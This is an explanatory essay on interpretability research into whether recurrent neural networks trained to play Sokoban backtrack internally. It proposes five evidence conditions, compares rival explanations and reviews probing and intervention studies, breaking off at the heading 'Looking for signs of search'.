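# Evidence standards for an internal backtrack in a neural network

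## What is backtracking, and where in a network could it happen?

Backtracking is a method of solving a problem by building a solution piece by piece. When the pieces so far cannot lead to a solution, the solver removes the latest ones and tries another continuation. The American mathematician D. H. Lehmer coined the word in the 1950s. Computer scientists use the method for Sudoku, parsing and many other problems in which a program can recognise a hopeless partial solution before completing it.

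Researchers who study the insides of neural networks now use the word "backtracking" too. Some networks solve mazes or box-pushing puzzles over many rounds of internal computation. When researchers translate such a network's internal numbers into a planned route, they sometimes see one plan disappear midway and another replace it. Whether the network backtracked depends on the computation behind that change, and the ordinary backtracking algorithm is the natural comparison.

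### Depth-first search in a small maze

In an example maze, a corridor runs upward from the start, square 0, through squares 1 to 5 to a junction at square 6. The left branch, L1 to L3, ends in a wall, and the right branch, R1 to R4, reaches the goal at R4.

Depth-first search is the textbook backtracking method for a maze like this. It follows one route to its end before trying another. The program keeps two records. One is the current path, where it adds and removes squares at the end, and the other is a list of every square it has visited. Suppose the program always tries left before right.

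| Moment | Path in store | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival at the junction | 0 to 6 | Finds two open continuations and takes the left one |
| End of the left branch | 0 to 6, L1, L2, L3 | Finds no unvisited neighbour of L3 |
| Retreat | 0 to 6 | Removes L3, then L2, then L1, because none of them has another exit |
| Second attempt | 0 to 6, R1 | Takes the remaining exit from the junction |
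| Goal | 0 to 6, R1 to R4 | Stops, with a route of ten moves |

The program detects the failure at L3, three squares after the choice that caused it. Until then, the left branch looks as good as the right one, and the program treats it as the route. The program then removes only three squares from the path and keeps the first seven, since nothing was wrong with them. It also keeps its list of visited squares. Without that list, it would turn left again at the junction and repeat the same dead end forever.

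Other programs solve the same maze without backtracking. Breadth-first search extends both branches together, one square at a time, so it holds two partial routes from the junction onward and stops extending the left one when it reaches a dead end. A cruder program could discard the whole path at L3 and start again from square 0 with an instruction to turn right at the junction, repeating the first six moves. All of these programs end with the same ten-move route, so someone who saw only that route could not tell which program had produced it.

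### Recurrent networks and what they carry

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose coefficients, called weights, are learned in training. In the simplest kind, numbers describing the input pass through each layer once and come out as an answer. A recurrent network also has a loop. At every step, it combines the input with a set of numbers, called the hidden state, carried over from the previous step. Each of these numbers is an activation, the value of one unit at one moment. Because the weights stay fixed after training, the network can keep intermediate results only in its hidden state.

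If the network holds anything like a partial route, it must therefore be in the hidden state, where a later step can extend, weaken or overwrite it. These changes need not show in the output. For a recurrent network steering an agent through the example maze, the plans "up the corridor, then left" and "up the corridor, then right" start with the same six moves. The hidden state could switch from one plan to the other while the agent is still in the corridor, and an onlooker would see six steps upward either way.

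Some recurrent networks widen this gap between computation and output by running the loop several times before each move. Each pass through the loop is called a tick. A network with three ticks per move would complete eighteen ticks on the way to the junction, and only every third one would produce a move.

### Sokoban and the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM agent

Most of the evidence on plans that change inside a network comes from one game and one network design. The game is Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle from the early 1980s in which the player is a warehouse keeper who must get every box onto a target square. The player moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time, on a grid of walls and floor. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if the square beyond is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good. If that corner is not a target, the level is lost,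 though the player can keep moving until time runs out.

This rule makes Sokoban useful here. In the example maze, an agent without any foresight can walk into the dead end and back out, wasting six moves. In Sokoban, a wrong push often can't be undone, so the agent usually has to correct a bad push while it is still only planned.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They wanted to know whether a fairly generic network could come to behave like a planner without a planning method built into its design or training. Earlier systems for such puzzles often combined an explicit model of the game, which predicts the next position from the current position and a move, with a search procedure that used it. The DRC has neither. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with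 reward as the only teaching signal: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for getting a box onto a target, minus 1 for taking a box off one, and a small penalty for every step. Training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than the network had predicted and lowers the probability of those that led to less. It never includes example plans or requires the network to produce a plan.

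The building block is the ConvLSTM, a recurrent module whose hidden state has the shape of an image. For a Sokoban level of ten by ten squares (the outer ring is always wall, which leaves eight by eight to play in), each module carries a stack of ten-by-ten grids, and every number in the stack belongs to one square of the board. Each grid is a channel. The main version of the network, DRC(3,3), stacks three such modules as layers, each with its own weights, and runs the stack three times before each move with the same weights every time. In symbols, if *s* is the hidden state left over from the previous move, *x* the encoded picture of the board and *f* one pass through the three layers, the state after the next move's computation is

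*s*′ = *f*(*f*(*f*(*s*, *x*), *x*), *x*).

Each *f* is one tick. The network runs its three layers on each of three ticks, which makes nine layers of computation per move. A small additional network then turns the top layer's final state into probabilities for the possible moves.

The formula includes *x* at every tick, so the network receives the board again each time. The design also feeds the board to every layer. At any tick, therefore, the network has the information it would need to improve its current plan, or to ignore that plan and compute a new one from the board.

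Inside a module, the step that stores and erases is simple enough to write down. Each module keeps a memory grid *c*, which it updates as

*c*(new) = *F* × *c*(old) + *I* × *candidate*,

where the multiplication runs number by number, and *F* and *I* (the forget gate and the input gate) are grids of values between 0 and 1 that the module computes from the board, from its own previous output and from the layer below. Where *F* is near 1 the old value stays. Where it is near 0 the old value goes. Because the gates have a separate value at every square, the design would allow the network to wipe a planned route from L1, L2 and L3 while leaving squares 0 to 5 untouched, much as depth-first search does. It would equally allow the network to keep two routes in different channels, or to wipe the lot. The architecture leaves all of these open, and only measurements on a trained network can narrow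 them down.

Information also takes time to cross the board. A module's recurrent connections reach only the neighbouring squares, so a signal from the end of a long corridor needs several layers or ticks to travel back. There are two shortcuts: a pooling step, which broadcasts a summary of each channel to every square at the next tick, and the early layers, which take in more than the neighbouring squares. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) multiplied out the early layers of a DRC and found that each gate takes in a nine-by-nine window of the board, or four squares in every direction. The wall that closes the left branch of the example maze is four squares from the junction, just inside that window, so a dead end would have to be longer than this one to be difficult for such a network.

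The depth-first program detects the wall only when it arrives next to it, whereas the network receives the whole board at the first tick. Any failure the network registers later therefore reflects information that was already in the input but that the computation had not yet applied to the plan.

Guez and colleagues also tested whether the network benefits from more time. At the start of a level, they fed it the same picture for up to ten extra steps and replaced its chosen action with one that does nothing, so the board stayed still while the hidden state kept changing. The DRC then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. That set included only levels that a smaller DRC had failed in ten attempts with its hidden state reset before every move. Guez and colleagues deliberately measured planning by behaviour, using how well the agent coped with new levels, how much training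 data it needed and how much extra time helped. A network that backtracks would be expected to play better after a pause, but so would one that slowly extends a single good plan.

Later work on the agent's internals uses newly trained copies. The group at FAR.AI trained one with about 1.3 million weights that takes in a ten-by-ten image with one pixel per square. For *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained another on a symbolic eight-by-eight version of the board. Both are DRC(3,3) networks, but a finding about one may not hold in detail for the other.

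### Reading a plan square by square

The hidden state of the FAR.AI network holds 192 unlabeled numbers, called activations, for each square of the board. To find out whether they contain a plan, researchers train a probe, which is a small separate classifier and usually a linear one. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It then outputs the answer with the highest score. Training the probe does not change the network.

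For Sokoban, Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict in which direction the agent will next push a box off a given square, with five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never. They let the agent play 3,000 levels and used what happened on every square as the correct answers for training. Their simplest probe used only one layer's 32 activations for the square, which gives it 160 weights. They trained a second probe in the same way to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. As a control, they trained probes on the raw board instead of the activations. These did far worse, so most of the information must come from computation that the network had already done.

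Running the probe on every square and drawing its outputs as arrows on the board shows the decoded plan. With a probe for the direction in which the agent will next leave each square, a backtrack in the example maze would look roughly as follows. The first decoded plan might have arrows pointing up on squares 0 to 5 and left on square 6, L1 and L2. A few ticks later, the corridor arrows are unchanged, but square 6 and R1 to R3 point right, and the probe's output for L1 and L2 is "never".

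How finely we can track such a change depends on when we read the activations. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on the state after the last tick of each move, and readings taken only then would miss a plan that appeared and disappeared within a single move. Taufeeque and colleagues can often do without a probe because they found individual channels, which they call path channels, whose activation at a square directly represents a planned move in one direction.

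Being able to decode a plan from a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the FAR.AI group, says that showing this requires changing the activations so that the decoded plan changes, then checking whether the agent's moves change with it.

### Moves, words and hidden plans

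People use "backtracking" for at least three different events, two of which are visible in the agent's behaviour. An agent can undo a move in the world, as when it walks to L3, meets the wall and walks back to the junction. That needs no plan, since a simple rule such as keeping one hand on the wall produces the same walk. Conversely, a plan can change while the agent's position tells an observer very little. The FAR.AI agent often paces at the start of a hard level, walking in a loop that returns the board to its earlier position. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) reported in *Pacing Outside the Box* that about 82 per cent of these loops disappeared when they gave the network an equal number of thinking steps beforehand, which suggests that the agent paces to gain computing time. Such a loop undoes every step on the board, but an observer can't tell from the moves alone whether any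 part of the plan is also undone.

The second kind of visible backtracking appears in the written reasoning of language models. A model may write a few lines of argument, then "wait, no", then a different argument. Bush and colleagues compare the DRC's changes of plan with the "aha moments" that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, reported in its written reasoning. The two are similar, but the evidence for them differs. A language model's written text is output that it then takes back in as input, and the abandoned argument stays on the page for anyone to check. The phrase "wait, no" is weak evidence about the activations behind it. A model might drop a plan internally well before it writes the phrase, or write it because such phrases are common at that point in a solution, with no internal plan to drop.

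Internal backtracking happens when a network revises a plan in its hidden state. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues use the word for a process that weakens part of a planned path in the activations before a box moves. The agent may be standing still or walking up a corridor that the old and new plans share, and it produces no written reasoning, so the evidence has to come from the activations and from what happens when someone alters them.

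## What must be shown before a change of plan counts as a backtrack?

*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) gives the usual definition of backtracking, "retracting decisions when encountering a dead end", which implies that the dead end causes the retreat. Anyone can confirm this for an ordinary program by reading its code, but a trained network has no such code. An observer who decodes a left-hand plan at one tick and a right-hand plan a few ticks later still has to show that something failed and that the failure caused the change.

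### Five conditions

Let *P*(*t*) be the plan in the hidden state at tick *t*. In the example maze, *A* is the corridor up to the junction, *L* is the left branch, a dead end, and *R* is the right branch, which reaches the goal. *F*(*L*) is an activation that marks the left branch as unworkable. The change from *A* + *L* to *A* + *R* is a backtrack if it meets five conditions.

1. Commitment: for several ticks, *P*(*t*) = *A* + *L*, and this plan drives what the network computes or does next.
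2. Failure signal: at a later tick *F*(*L*) becomes active. It stays inactive when the left branch is open.
3. Retraction: *L* then disappears from the hidden state, while *A* remains there throughout.
4. New continuation: the network builds *R* onto the end of *A*.
5. Dependence: if someone holds *F*(*L*) at its open-branch value and changes nothing else, *L* stays.

Without the commitment condition, a mere check would count as a backtrack. Suppose a network represents one exit from a junction, tests it for a dead end, and erases it if it fails before moving on to the next. The left branch might be erased because it failed, and the right branch would then replace it. But nothing else in the computation relied on the left branch, and the agent would not have walked into it. Commitment is a matter of degree, and researchers have not agreed on how many ticks a plan must last.

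The failure signal must be specific to the plan, because otherwise a clock signal could count as one. For example, a network might delete the last few moves of its plan every ninth tick and replace them with different ones. Blocking the clock signal would stop the deletion, so the clock would pass the dependence test, even though the network would also delete moves from a plan that reached the goal.

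The corridor must survive to distinguish a backtrack from a restart, in which the network would react to *F*(*L*) by wiping its whole plan, then plan the corridor again and turn right at the junction. In Sokoban, "the part before the branch point" must be defined carefully, because a plan contains routes for four boxes and has no single order. Matthew Ginsberg's *Dynamic Backtracking* (1993) discusses a similar difficulty in classical search. In its example, a program colours a map of the United States, starting with the states along the Mississippi. It colours part of the West, finishes the East and then gets stuck in the West. Older methods that return to the source of the trouble discard the colours in the East on the way, although the states along the Mississippi isolate the East from the West. Ginsberg's method keeps those colours. A network may therefore keep or lose unrelated later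 work and still backtrack, but it must keep the part of the plan that led up to the failed choice.

The continuation has to be new because the network might have held *A* + *R* all along. Suppose the left-hand plan was stronger and steered the agent until *F*(*L*) removed it, and a complete right-hand plan then took over. The network would then have chosen between finished plans, which is closer to breadth-first search than to backtracking. Some trace of the right exit before the switch is harmless, since an ordinary depth-first program also records untried exits, but a route already worked out as far as R4 would count against a backtrack. This condition also excludes cases where a plan vanishes and nothing replaces it. Bush and colleagues saw this on some boards without an agent, where their network formed a plan and many steps later represented none.

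Showing that the change of plan depends on *F*(*L*) rules out coincidence. Even if the network commits to the left branch and *F*(*L*) appears just before that branch fades, the fading may have another cause. For example, a right-hand route growing backward from the goal could reach the junction at the same tick and suppress the left branch, while *F*(*L*) only lowers the network's estimate of its future reward. The events would occur in the right order, but blocking *F*(*L*) would not change the plan. A negative result also needs some caution. If the network has two failure signals for the same wall, blocking one will not stop the left branch from fading, so the experimenter has to block both.

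### Should the network have to remember failed branches?

Depth-first search keeps a list of visited squares. *Planning with Brain-inspired AI* (2020) includes such a record in its definition of backtracking, which requires an agent to memorise the routes it has searched or the options it has tried. Ginsberg's version of depth-first search keeps a separate set *E*(*i*) of eliminated options for each choice *i*. When no options remain for the next choice, the program removes its last choice from the partial solution, adds the removed option to that choice's set and picks again from what is left. In the example maze, once the program has returned to the junction, the set there contains "left", so only "right" remains.

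Arguably, a network should meet this requirement too, since without a record it could alternate between the two branches indefinitely. Ginsberg also points out that a search that backtracks has implicitly concluded that an option leads to no solution. A stored record would be good evidence that the network had reached such a conclusion and had not simply lost the plan.

However, a network that receives the whole board at every tick has less need of a record, because the wall at the end of the left branch can activate *F*(*L*) again each time the plan starts to grow in that direction. Even in classical search, the record need not be permanent. Ginsberg's method discards an elimination once the choices it was based on have changed, and it still always terminates. Memory makes a search systematic, but a person who forgets a dead end and walks into it twice has still backtracked twice.

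It seems better to require memory of tried branches only when someone claims that a network runs a complete backtracking search, and not for a single backtrack. There is little evidence on such memory. In their 2025 work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied some of the network's weights by 1.4 and gave it a 40-by-40 board. The decoded plan got stuck in a loop, and the network did not explore other paths. A network without a reliable record of tried branches might well behave this way, but the altered weights or the size of the board, which had sixteen times the area of the training boards, could also have caused the loop.

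A more direct test would remove the wall after the network has dropped the left branch. If the network stored its rejection, it should keep avoiding the branch for a while, but if it relied on the board, it should be able to plan through the branch again at once. Bush and colleagues did remove walls partway through some levels, though not to test memory. In three of the five levels they illustrate, the decoded plan switched to the newly opened, shorter route. They suggest that it did not switch in the other two because the agent treats some routes as complete and stops searching. A stored rejection could have the same effect, but there is no evidence that the agent had tried the blocked route.

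### Three rival explanations

At least three other processes can turn a decoded left-hand plan into a decoded right-hand one.

An unstable probe can make it look as if the network has backtracked, because the probe's output can change when the network's plan does not. Bush and colleagues report that decoded plans often contain mistakes, which almost always disappear in later decoded plans. They interpret most of these mistakes as plans that the agent considers on the way to its final one. But a probe that fits half-formed early activations badly would also produce mistakes that later disappear.

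With parallel candidates, the hidden state holds *A* + *L* and *A* + *R* at the same time, and the balance between them shifts. With recomputation, the network computes *A* + *R* from the board, as it would with an empty hidden state, and overwrites the old plan with the result.

Each pair of invented numbers below gives the confidence that a probe on square 6 might assign to "left" and "right", in that order, at one of six successive ticks. The probe's other three answers share the remaining confidence equally.

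| Tick (invented data) | Top-ranked plan | Backtrack | Unstable probe | Parallel candidates | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0.70 / 0.05 | 0.46 / 0.42 | 0.56 / 0.40 | 0.70 / 0.05 |
| 2 | left | 0.88 / 0.03 | 0.49 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.42 | 0.88 / 0.03 |
| 3 | left | 0.35 / 0.10 | 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.46 | 0.35 / 0.10 |
| 4 | right | 0.08 / 0.55 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 0.46 / 0.51 | 0.08 / 0.55 |
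| 5 | right | 0.04 / 0.80 | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.04 / 0.80 |
| 6 | right | 0.03 / 0.88 | 0.41 / 0.48 | 0.32 / 0.65 | 0.03 / 0.88 |

All four explanations produce left three times and then right three times, so they would all pass the rule in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026). That rule, which applies to a language model's answers, requires one answer to lead for at least three steps and then a different, final answer to lead for at least three.

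The confidences help a little, because with parallel candidates "right" is a close second from the start, whereas in a backtrack it stays near zero until confidence in "left" drops sharply. But a noisy probe can also produce a near-tie, and a probe that is badly wrong at early ticks can still be highly confident, which would reproduce the backtrack column. The columns for backtracking and recomputation are deliberately identical, because the two processes differ in what happens to the corridor, which a probe on square 6 does not cover.

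To tell the explanations apart, researchers need several kinds of evidence.

| Explanation | Timing | Right branch before the switch | Corridor during the switch | Effect of interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtrack | *F*(*L*) comes first, then *L* fades, then *R* grows from the junction | No worked-out route | Stays in place, and the network goes on using it | Blocking *F*(*L*) keeps *L*; erasing the corridor disrupts the new plan |
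| Unstable probe | The switch comes at another tick, or not at all, with a different probe | Depends on the probe | May flicker along with the rest | Edits that reverse the probe's output need not change the agent's moves |
| Parallel candidates | *R* is present before *F*(*L*); the balance may shift without any failure | Route already there | Stays in place, because both plans share it | Erasing the early *R* delays or prevents the switch |
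| Recomputation | The new plan takes about as long as planning from an empty hidden state | No worked-out route | Wiped and rebuilt, or overwritten with the same moves | Erasing the old plan leaves the new one unchanged |

The corridor column is weaker evidence than it looks, because only one corridor leads to the junction. A network that plans from scratch will choose the same moves again, and if it overwrites the old moves directly, there will be no visible gap. A surviving prefix is stronger evidence when the old plan contained an arbitrary detail, such as one of two equally short ways around a pillar. A revised plan should keep that detail, but a recomputed one need not.

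Timing can also mislead, because events can occur in the right order by coincidence, and readings taken once per move may miss the order altogether. The interventions are the strongest evidence because they are the only entries in the table that test causation.

### How the published definitions compare

The main papers on plans in Sokoban networks define their terms carefully, but they were asking whether the network plans, and revision of a plan needs more. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They then say when a network causally represents one. Let *z*(*t*) be the network's activations at time *t*, *s*(*k*) a possible later position in the game, and *m* a simple model such as a linear probe. First, *m* must predict the later actions well on average:

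*a*(*k*) ≈ *m*(*z*(*t*), *s*(*k*)) for *k* > *t*.

Second, the relation must still hold after someone modifies *z*(*t*), so that changing the decoded plan changes the actions to match. Editing the decoded direction of a box changed the agent's action accordingly in about 49 per cent of cases. The figure was about 82 per cent when all three alternative directions were tried and success with any one of them counted.

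This definition covers much of commitment, since it requires the plan to be present and to drive behaviour. But it applies to one moment at a time, so a network with *A* + *L* at tick 3 and *A* + *R* at tick 4 could satisfy it at both ticks, whatever happened in between. The definition therefore does not require persistence, and it also omits the other four conditions.

Their definition of search adds a process: the network generates several partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. Failure signals could be part of the evaluation, but the definition does not require retraction, a surviving prefix or dependence. It also fits textbook backtracking poorly. The depth-first program in the example maze holds one route at a time and accepts the first that reaches the goal, without comparing values. A program that generates both complete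 routes and picks the better one fully meets the definition but never backtracks.

For this reason, the paper's low-confidence finding that the network probably does not search leaves the question of backtracking open. The researchers looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. In one level, they saw the decoded route of a box change partway through. They took this as some evidence that the network considers several plans, though they found no sign of two plans present at the same time.

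Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Their probes test the first condition and their interventions on the decoded plan test the third, which together give good support for commitment. The second condition, evaluation, is the closest to a failure signal, but their evidence for it is mostly that bad decoded plans are replaced by better ones. If the change of plan is the evidence for an evaluation, it can't also show that the evaluation caused the change. Their interventions test whether the plan affects the moves, but dependence is about whether the failure signal affects the plan. Their test also doesn't require the early part of the plan to survive or the replacement to be new.

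Two recent definitions of planning in language models have the same gap, since they concern how a plan shapes the output and require nothing about how a model gives a plan up. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) requires an internal representation of a planned word to cause the model both to produce that word later and to write a context that leads up to it, so successful probing is not enough. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses two similar criteria and reports cases in which a small model, Gemma-2-2B, chose wrongly among several competing plans.

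The 2025 account by Taufeeque and colleagues comes closest to the full standard. They describe negative activations that start at an obstacle, spread back along the planned path and remove its last few steps. Another path can then emerge, and they call this "a form of backtracking". Their account includes a failure signal, a partial retraction and a new path, and they tested dependence by changing the sign of the activations at walls. It does not show whether the other path was already present in the hidden state before the first one failed.

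## What do the decoded plans of Sokoban-playing agents show?

In several levels that Bush and colleagues illustrate, the DRC's decoded plan first shows a box taking a short route and then, a few ticks later, a longer one. The pictures look much like the change from the left branch to the right branch in the example maze. How much evidence of backtracking they provide depends on what their arrows represent.

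### What the arrows stand for

For every square, one probe decodes the agent approach direction, which is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The other decodes the box push direction, which is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Both quantities concern only the next such event, so the correct value for a square changes once that event has happened. When the agent pushes a box off a square that no other box will cross, the arrow there should change to "never". An arrow that vanishes during ordinary play may therefore mark a step the agent has completed rather than one the network has dropped.

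The arrows also don't show when each move will happen. They don't show which box the agent will push first or, where two paths cross, which one it will take. Bush and colleagues also looked for a plan with timing by training larger probes, which take in a whole layer at once, to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only modestly better than probes on the raw board, so the network does not seem to store its plan as a timed list of moves. An observer has to follow the arrows from a box to find which square comes last, whereas depth-first search keeps its path in order.

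Bush and colleagues trained the probes on about 106,600 positions from 3,000 levels and tested them on another 25,700 positions from 1,000 levels. The agent never uses most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore scored the probes by F1. For a given answer, such as "left", F1 combines precision (the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true "left" squares that it finds). Macro F1 is the average over all five answers. The table gives the range of F1 over the four directions, using layer 2 for boxes and layer 3 for the agent.

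| Quantity | Input to the probe | Agent's activations | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box push direction | One square | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0 to 0.31 |
| Box push direction | Three-by-three window | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.40 to 0.42 |
| Agent approach direction | One square | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0 to 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | Three-by-three window | 0.87 | 0.33 to 0.35 |

The one-square comparison puts the raw-board probe at a slight disadvantage, since a single square shows only what is standing on it. The three-by-three comparison is fairer, and the gap is still wide. Widening the window hardly improves the layer 2 probe for box pushes, which suggests that the network stores the planned direction at the square it concerns. However, these scores are averages over whole games, and a probe may be less reliable in the first few ticks, when the interesting changes of plan happen.

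### A plugged corridor and a contested target

Bush and colleagues call one kind of change "evaluative" planning. In one of their examples, they read layer 2 at each of the first six ticks. At the first tick, the arrows take the upper-left box down through a corridor to the target nearest the centre. This is the shortest route, but it can't work because the box would block the corridor. The agent then couldn't get to the left of the box to push it onto the target, or reach another box and target in the lower left. Over the following ticks, the arrows through the corridor disappear and a longer route that avoids it appears.

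An example of what they call "adaptive" planning comes from the same layer and the same six ticks. At ticks 1 to 3, the arrows lead both the upper-left and the lower-left box to the leftmost target, which is the only one the upper-left box can reach. At ticks 4 and 5, the lower-left box's route changes to lead to one of the targets at the top right.

The contested target is a more promising case for backtracking than the corridor because the conflict arises in the plan. The network receives the shape of the corridor at the first tick, but two routes can compete for one target only after the network has planned both, so whatever resolves the conflict must take the plan as input. However, the network may have been slow to work out from the board where the lower-left box should go, and would have changed that box's route with or without a competitor. The timing doesn't settle which explanation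 is right. With three ticks per move, tick 4 is normally the first one after the agent has acted, so the network's input may have changed just before its plan did.

Bush and colleagues built these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, and they chose five examples of each kind for display. They don't report how often either kind of change occurs, on these levels or on ordinary ones. Each example comes from a single layer (for each kind, one from layer 1, two from layer 2 and two from layer 3), so a reader can't tell whether the other layers changed at the same tick or at all.

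Taufeeque and colleagues found a counterexample in one training level, where the FAR.AI agent never settles which of two boxes to leave on a target. It pushes one box onto the target, takes it off, pushes the second box there and repeats the cycle. They compare this with Sussman's anomaly, a classic failure of planners that work on one goal at a time and undo it while pursuing the next. They report that such cases are rare.

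The other counterexample is a level with two equally good paths. The agent takes three steps to the right, then returns to the start and goes left, although nothing blocks the right-hand path. When the researchers edited the activations at the first step to favour one path, the agent followed it without turning back. An agent can evidently turn back when nothing is wrong with its path, so a reversal alone is poor evidence of a failure signal.

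### Steering the agent by editing its plan

Bush and colleagues also edited the decoded plan and watched what the agent did. If *w*(*k*) is the probe's list of weights for answer *k*, and *g* the list of 32 activations at a square in one layer, the edit is

*g*(new) = *g* + *w*(*k*),

which pushes the network towards representing answer *k* at that square.

The researchers used two sets of 200 levels, each made from 25 hand-built designs in eight rotated or reflected versions. The agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path in one set, and push one box to a target by a short or a long route in the other. Without edits, it took the short option. The researchers added the "never" weights to the squares of the short option at every step. They also added the weights for a direction to the first square of the long option until the agent had used that square. An edit succeeded only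 if the agent then solved the level by the long option. As a control, they repeated the edits with weights from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar size.

| Edited layer | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box route: trained probe | Box route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

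The results for the last layer are the clearest. The random controls for the agent's path varied widely between the five probes, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points in layer 3, so at least one set of random weights must have diverted the agent often. That may be because each level offers only two paths, and any edit that disrupts the short one leaves only the long one. When the researchers left out the "never" weights, the success rate fell much further for the agent's path than for box routes. Much of the 98.8 per cent success rate therefore seems to depend on suppressing the short path.

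These experiments are good evidence for one part of commitment, that the plan drives what the agent does. In the illustrated levels, the decoded plan also changes to the long option, which suggests that the network builds on the edited squares. They provide less evidence that the network sticks with a plan. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used edits to keep a box on a roundabout route for four steps. When they stopped editing at the fifth, the agent switched to a shorter route. They report that this happens in most cases where they stop enforcing a poor plan.

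The experiments provide no evidence about failure or retraction, because the researchers, rather than the network, retracted the route. They show only that the network can switch to another route when it loses one.

A third set of 200 levels comes closer. In these, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a reward but seals the corridor. Without thinking steps, the agent solved none of them. Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plan at a single square at the mouth of the corridor, adding the direction in which the agent would walk in. In layer 2, this was highly successful, although the edit added nothing about the near box. Editing the planned push of the near box worked no better in layer 2 than an edit with random weights, but in layer 3 it worked much better than editing the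 agent's path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3.

If so, inserting one part of a plan can make the network drop another part. This is causal evidence about a change of plan, which the ordinary steering experiments don't provide. But the inserted arrow marks a useful path through the corridor and doesn't mark the bad push as a failure. The new path may simply have outweighed the push.

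### Extra thinking time

Guez and colleagues found in 2019 that the DRC solves more levels after a pause. In the FAR.AI replication, six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points, and performance dipped slightly beyond 16 steps. With six steps, 6.87 per cent of levels went from unsolved to solved, but 2.23 per cent went the other way, so longer computation sometimes replaces a good plan with a worse one. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that the benefit emerges early in training, then slowly fades on the easier levels.

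To examine the plan during such a pause, Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 levels and applied the probes after each of the 15 ticks. Macro F1, which here compares the decoded plan with what the agent later does, rose over the ticks for both quantities in all three layers. The rise means that the plan converges on the agent's eventual behaviour, but it doesn't show how the plan changes along the way.

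In a more informative experiment, they built more levels with a box at the mouth of a corridor and varied the corridor's length from 2 to 14 squares, with 80 levels for each length. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with 2-square corridors, two steps for 10-square corridors, and three for 14-square corridors.

In the illustrated levels with the longest corridor, the decoded plan at first has the agent pushing the near box straight onto its target. Meanwhile, a path for the agent grows backward from the far box. When the path reaches the mouth of the corridor, the plan changes to have the agent push the near box out of the way. A longer corridor would delay this change because the path would take longer to reach the mouth.

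Here the network does drop a planned move before making it. But during the pause it mostly adds a long path, and it removes the old push only when that path appears. One would expect this order if a route growing back from the goal displaced the old plan, with no separate failure signal. But a conflict check that marks the push as unworkable once the path is complete could produce the same order, so the pictures alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

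### Pacing as a way to gain time

In ordinary play, the agent gets no thinking steps and often walks in loops instead. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops, which they call cycles, on medium-difficulty levels after merging overlapping ones. Most began in the first five steps. Every move incurs a small penalty, which raises the question of why training did not eliminate the cycles.

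If the agent paces to improve its plan, the plan should be poor when a cycle begins and improve quickly during the cycle. The researchers tested this on hard levels with their probe for box directions. They paired each step in a cycle with a step outside any cycle at the same point in another game.

| Measure | Cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the decoded plan at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
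| Gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

Both predictions hold on average, though the distributions overlap, and the researchers accept that some cycles may be accidental. The pairing also matches the time in the game but not the quality of the plan. A plan that scores 51 per cent has more room to improve than one that scores 68 per cent, so some of the faster gain might have occurred without any pacing.

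The interventions are more convincing. The original agent had no action for standing still, so the researchers trained new versions with a no-op, an action that does nothing. The penalty for a move was always 0.1, while the penalty for a no-op ranged from 0.05 to 0.1. Agents with a smaller no-op penalty used more no-ops, but the total number of steps spent in cycles, including no-ops, stayed roughly constant, so the no-ops replaced other stalling moves.

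Forcing the original agent to take six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of its early cycles. When the researchers replaced a single cycle with as many thinking steps as the cycle had taken, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. The cycles therefore seem to do little beyond giving the agent time to think.

The researchers trained a probe to tell whether the agent was in a cycle, and it reached an F1 of only 31.0 per cent, against 12.8 per cent for always answering yes. They concluded that the network probably doesn't represent being in a cycle. An internal signal that the plan is inadequate may still start the pacing, since the probe was not trained to find one.

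### Looking for signs of search

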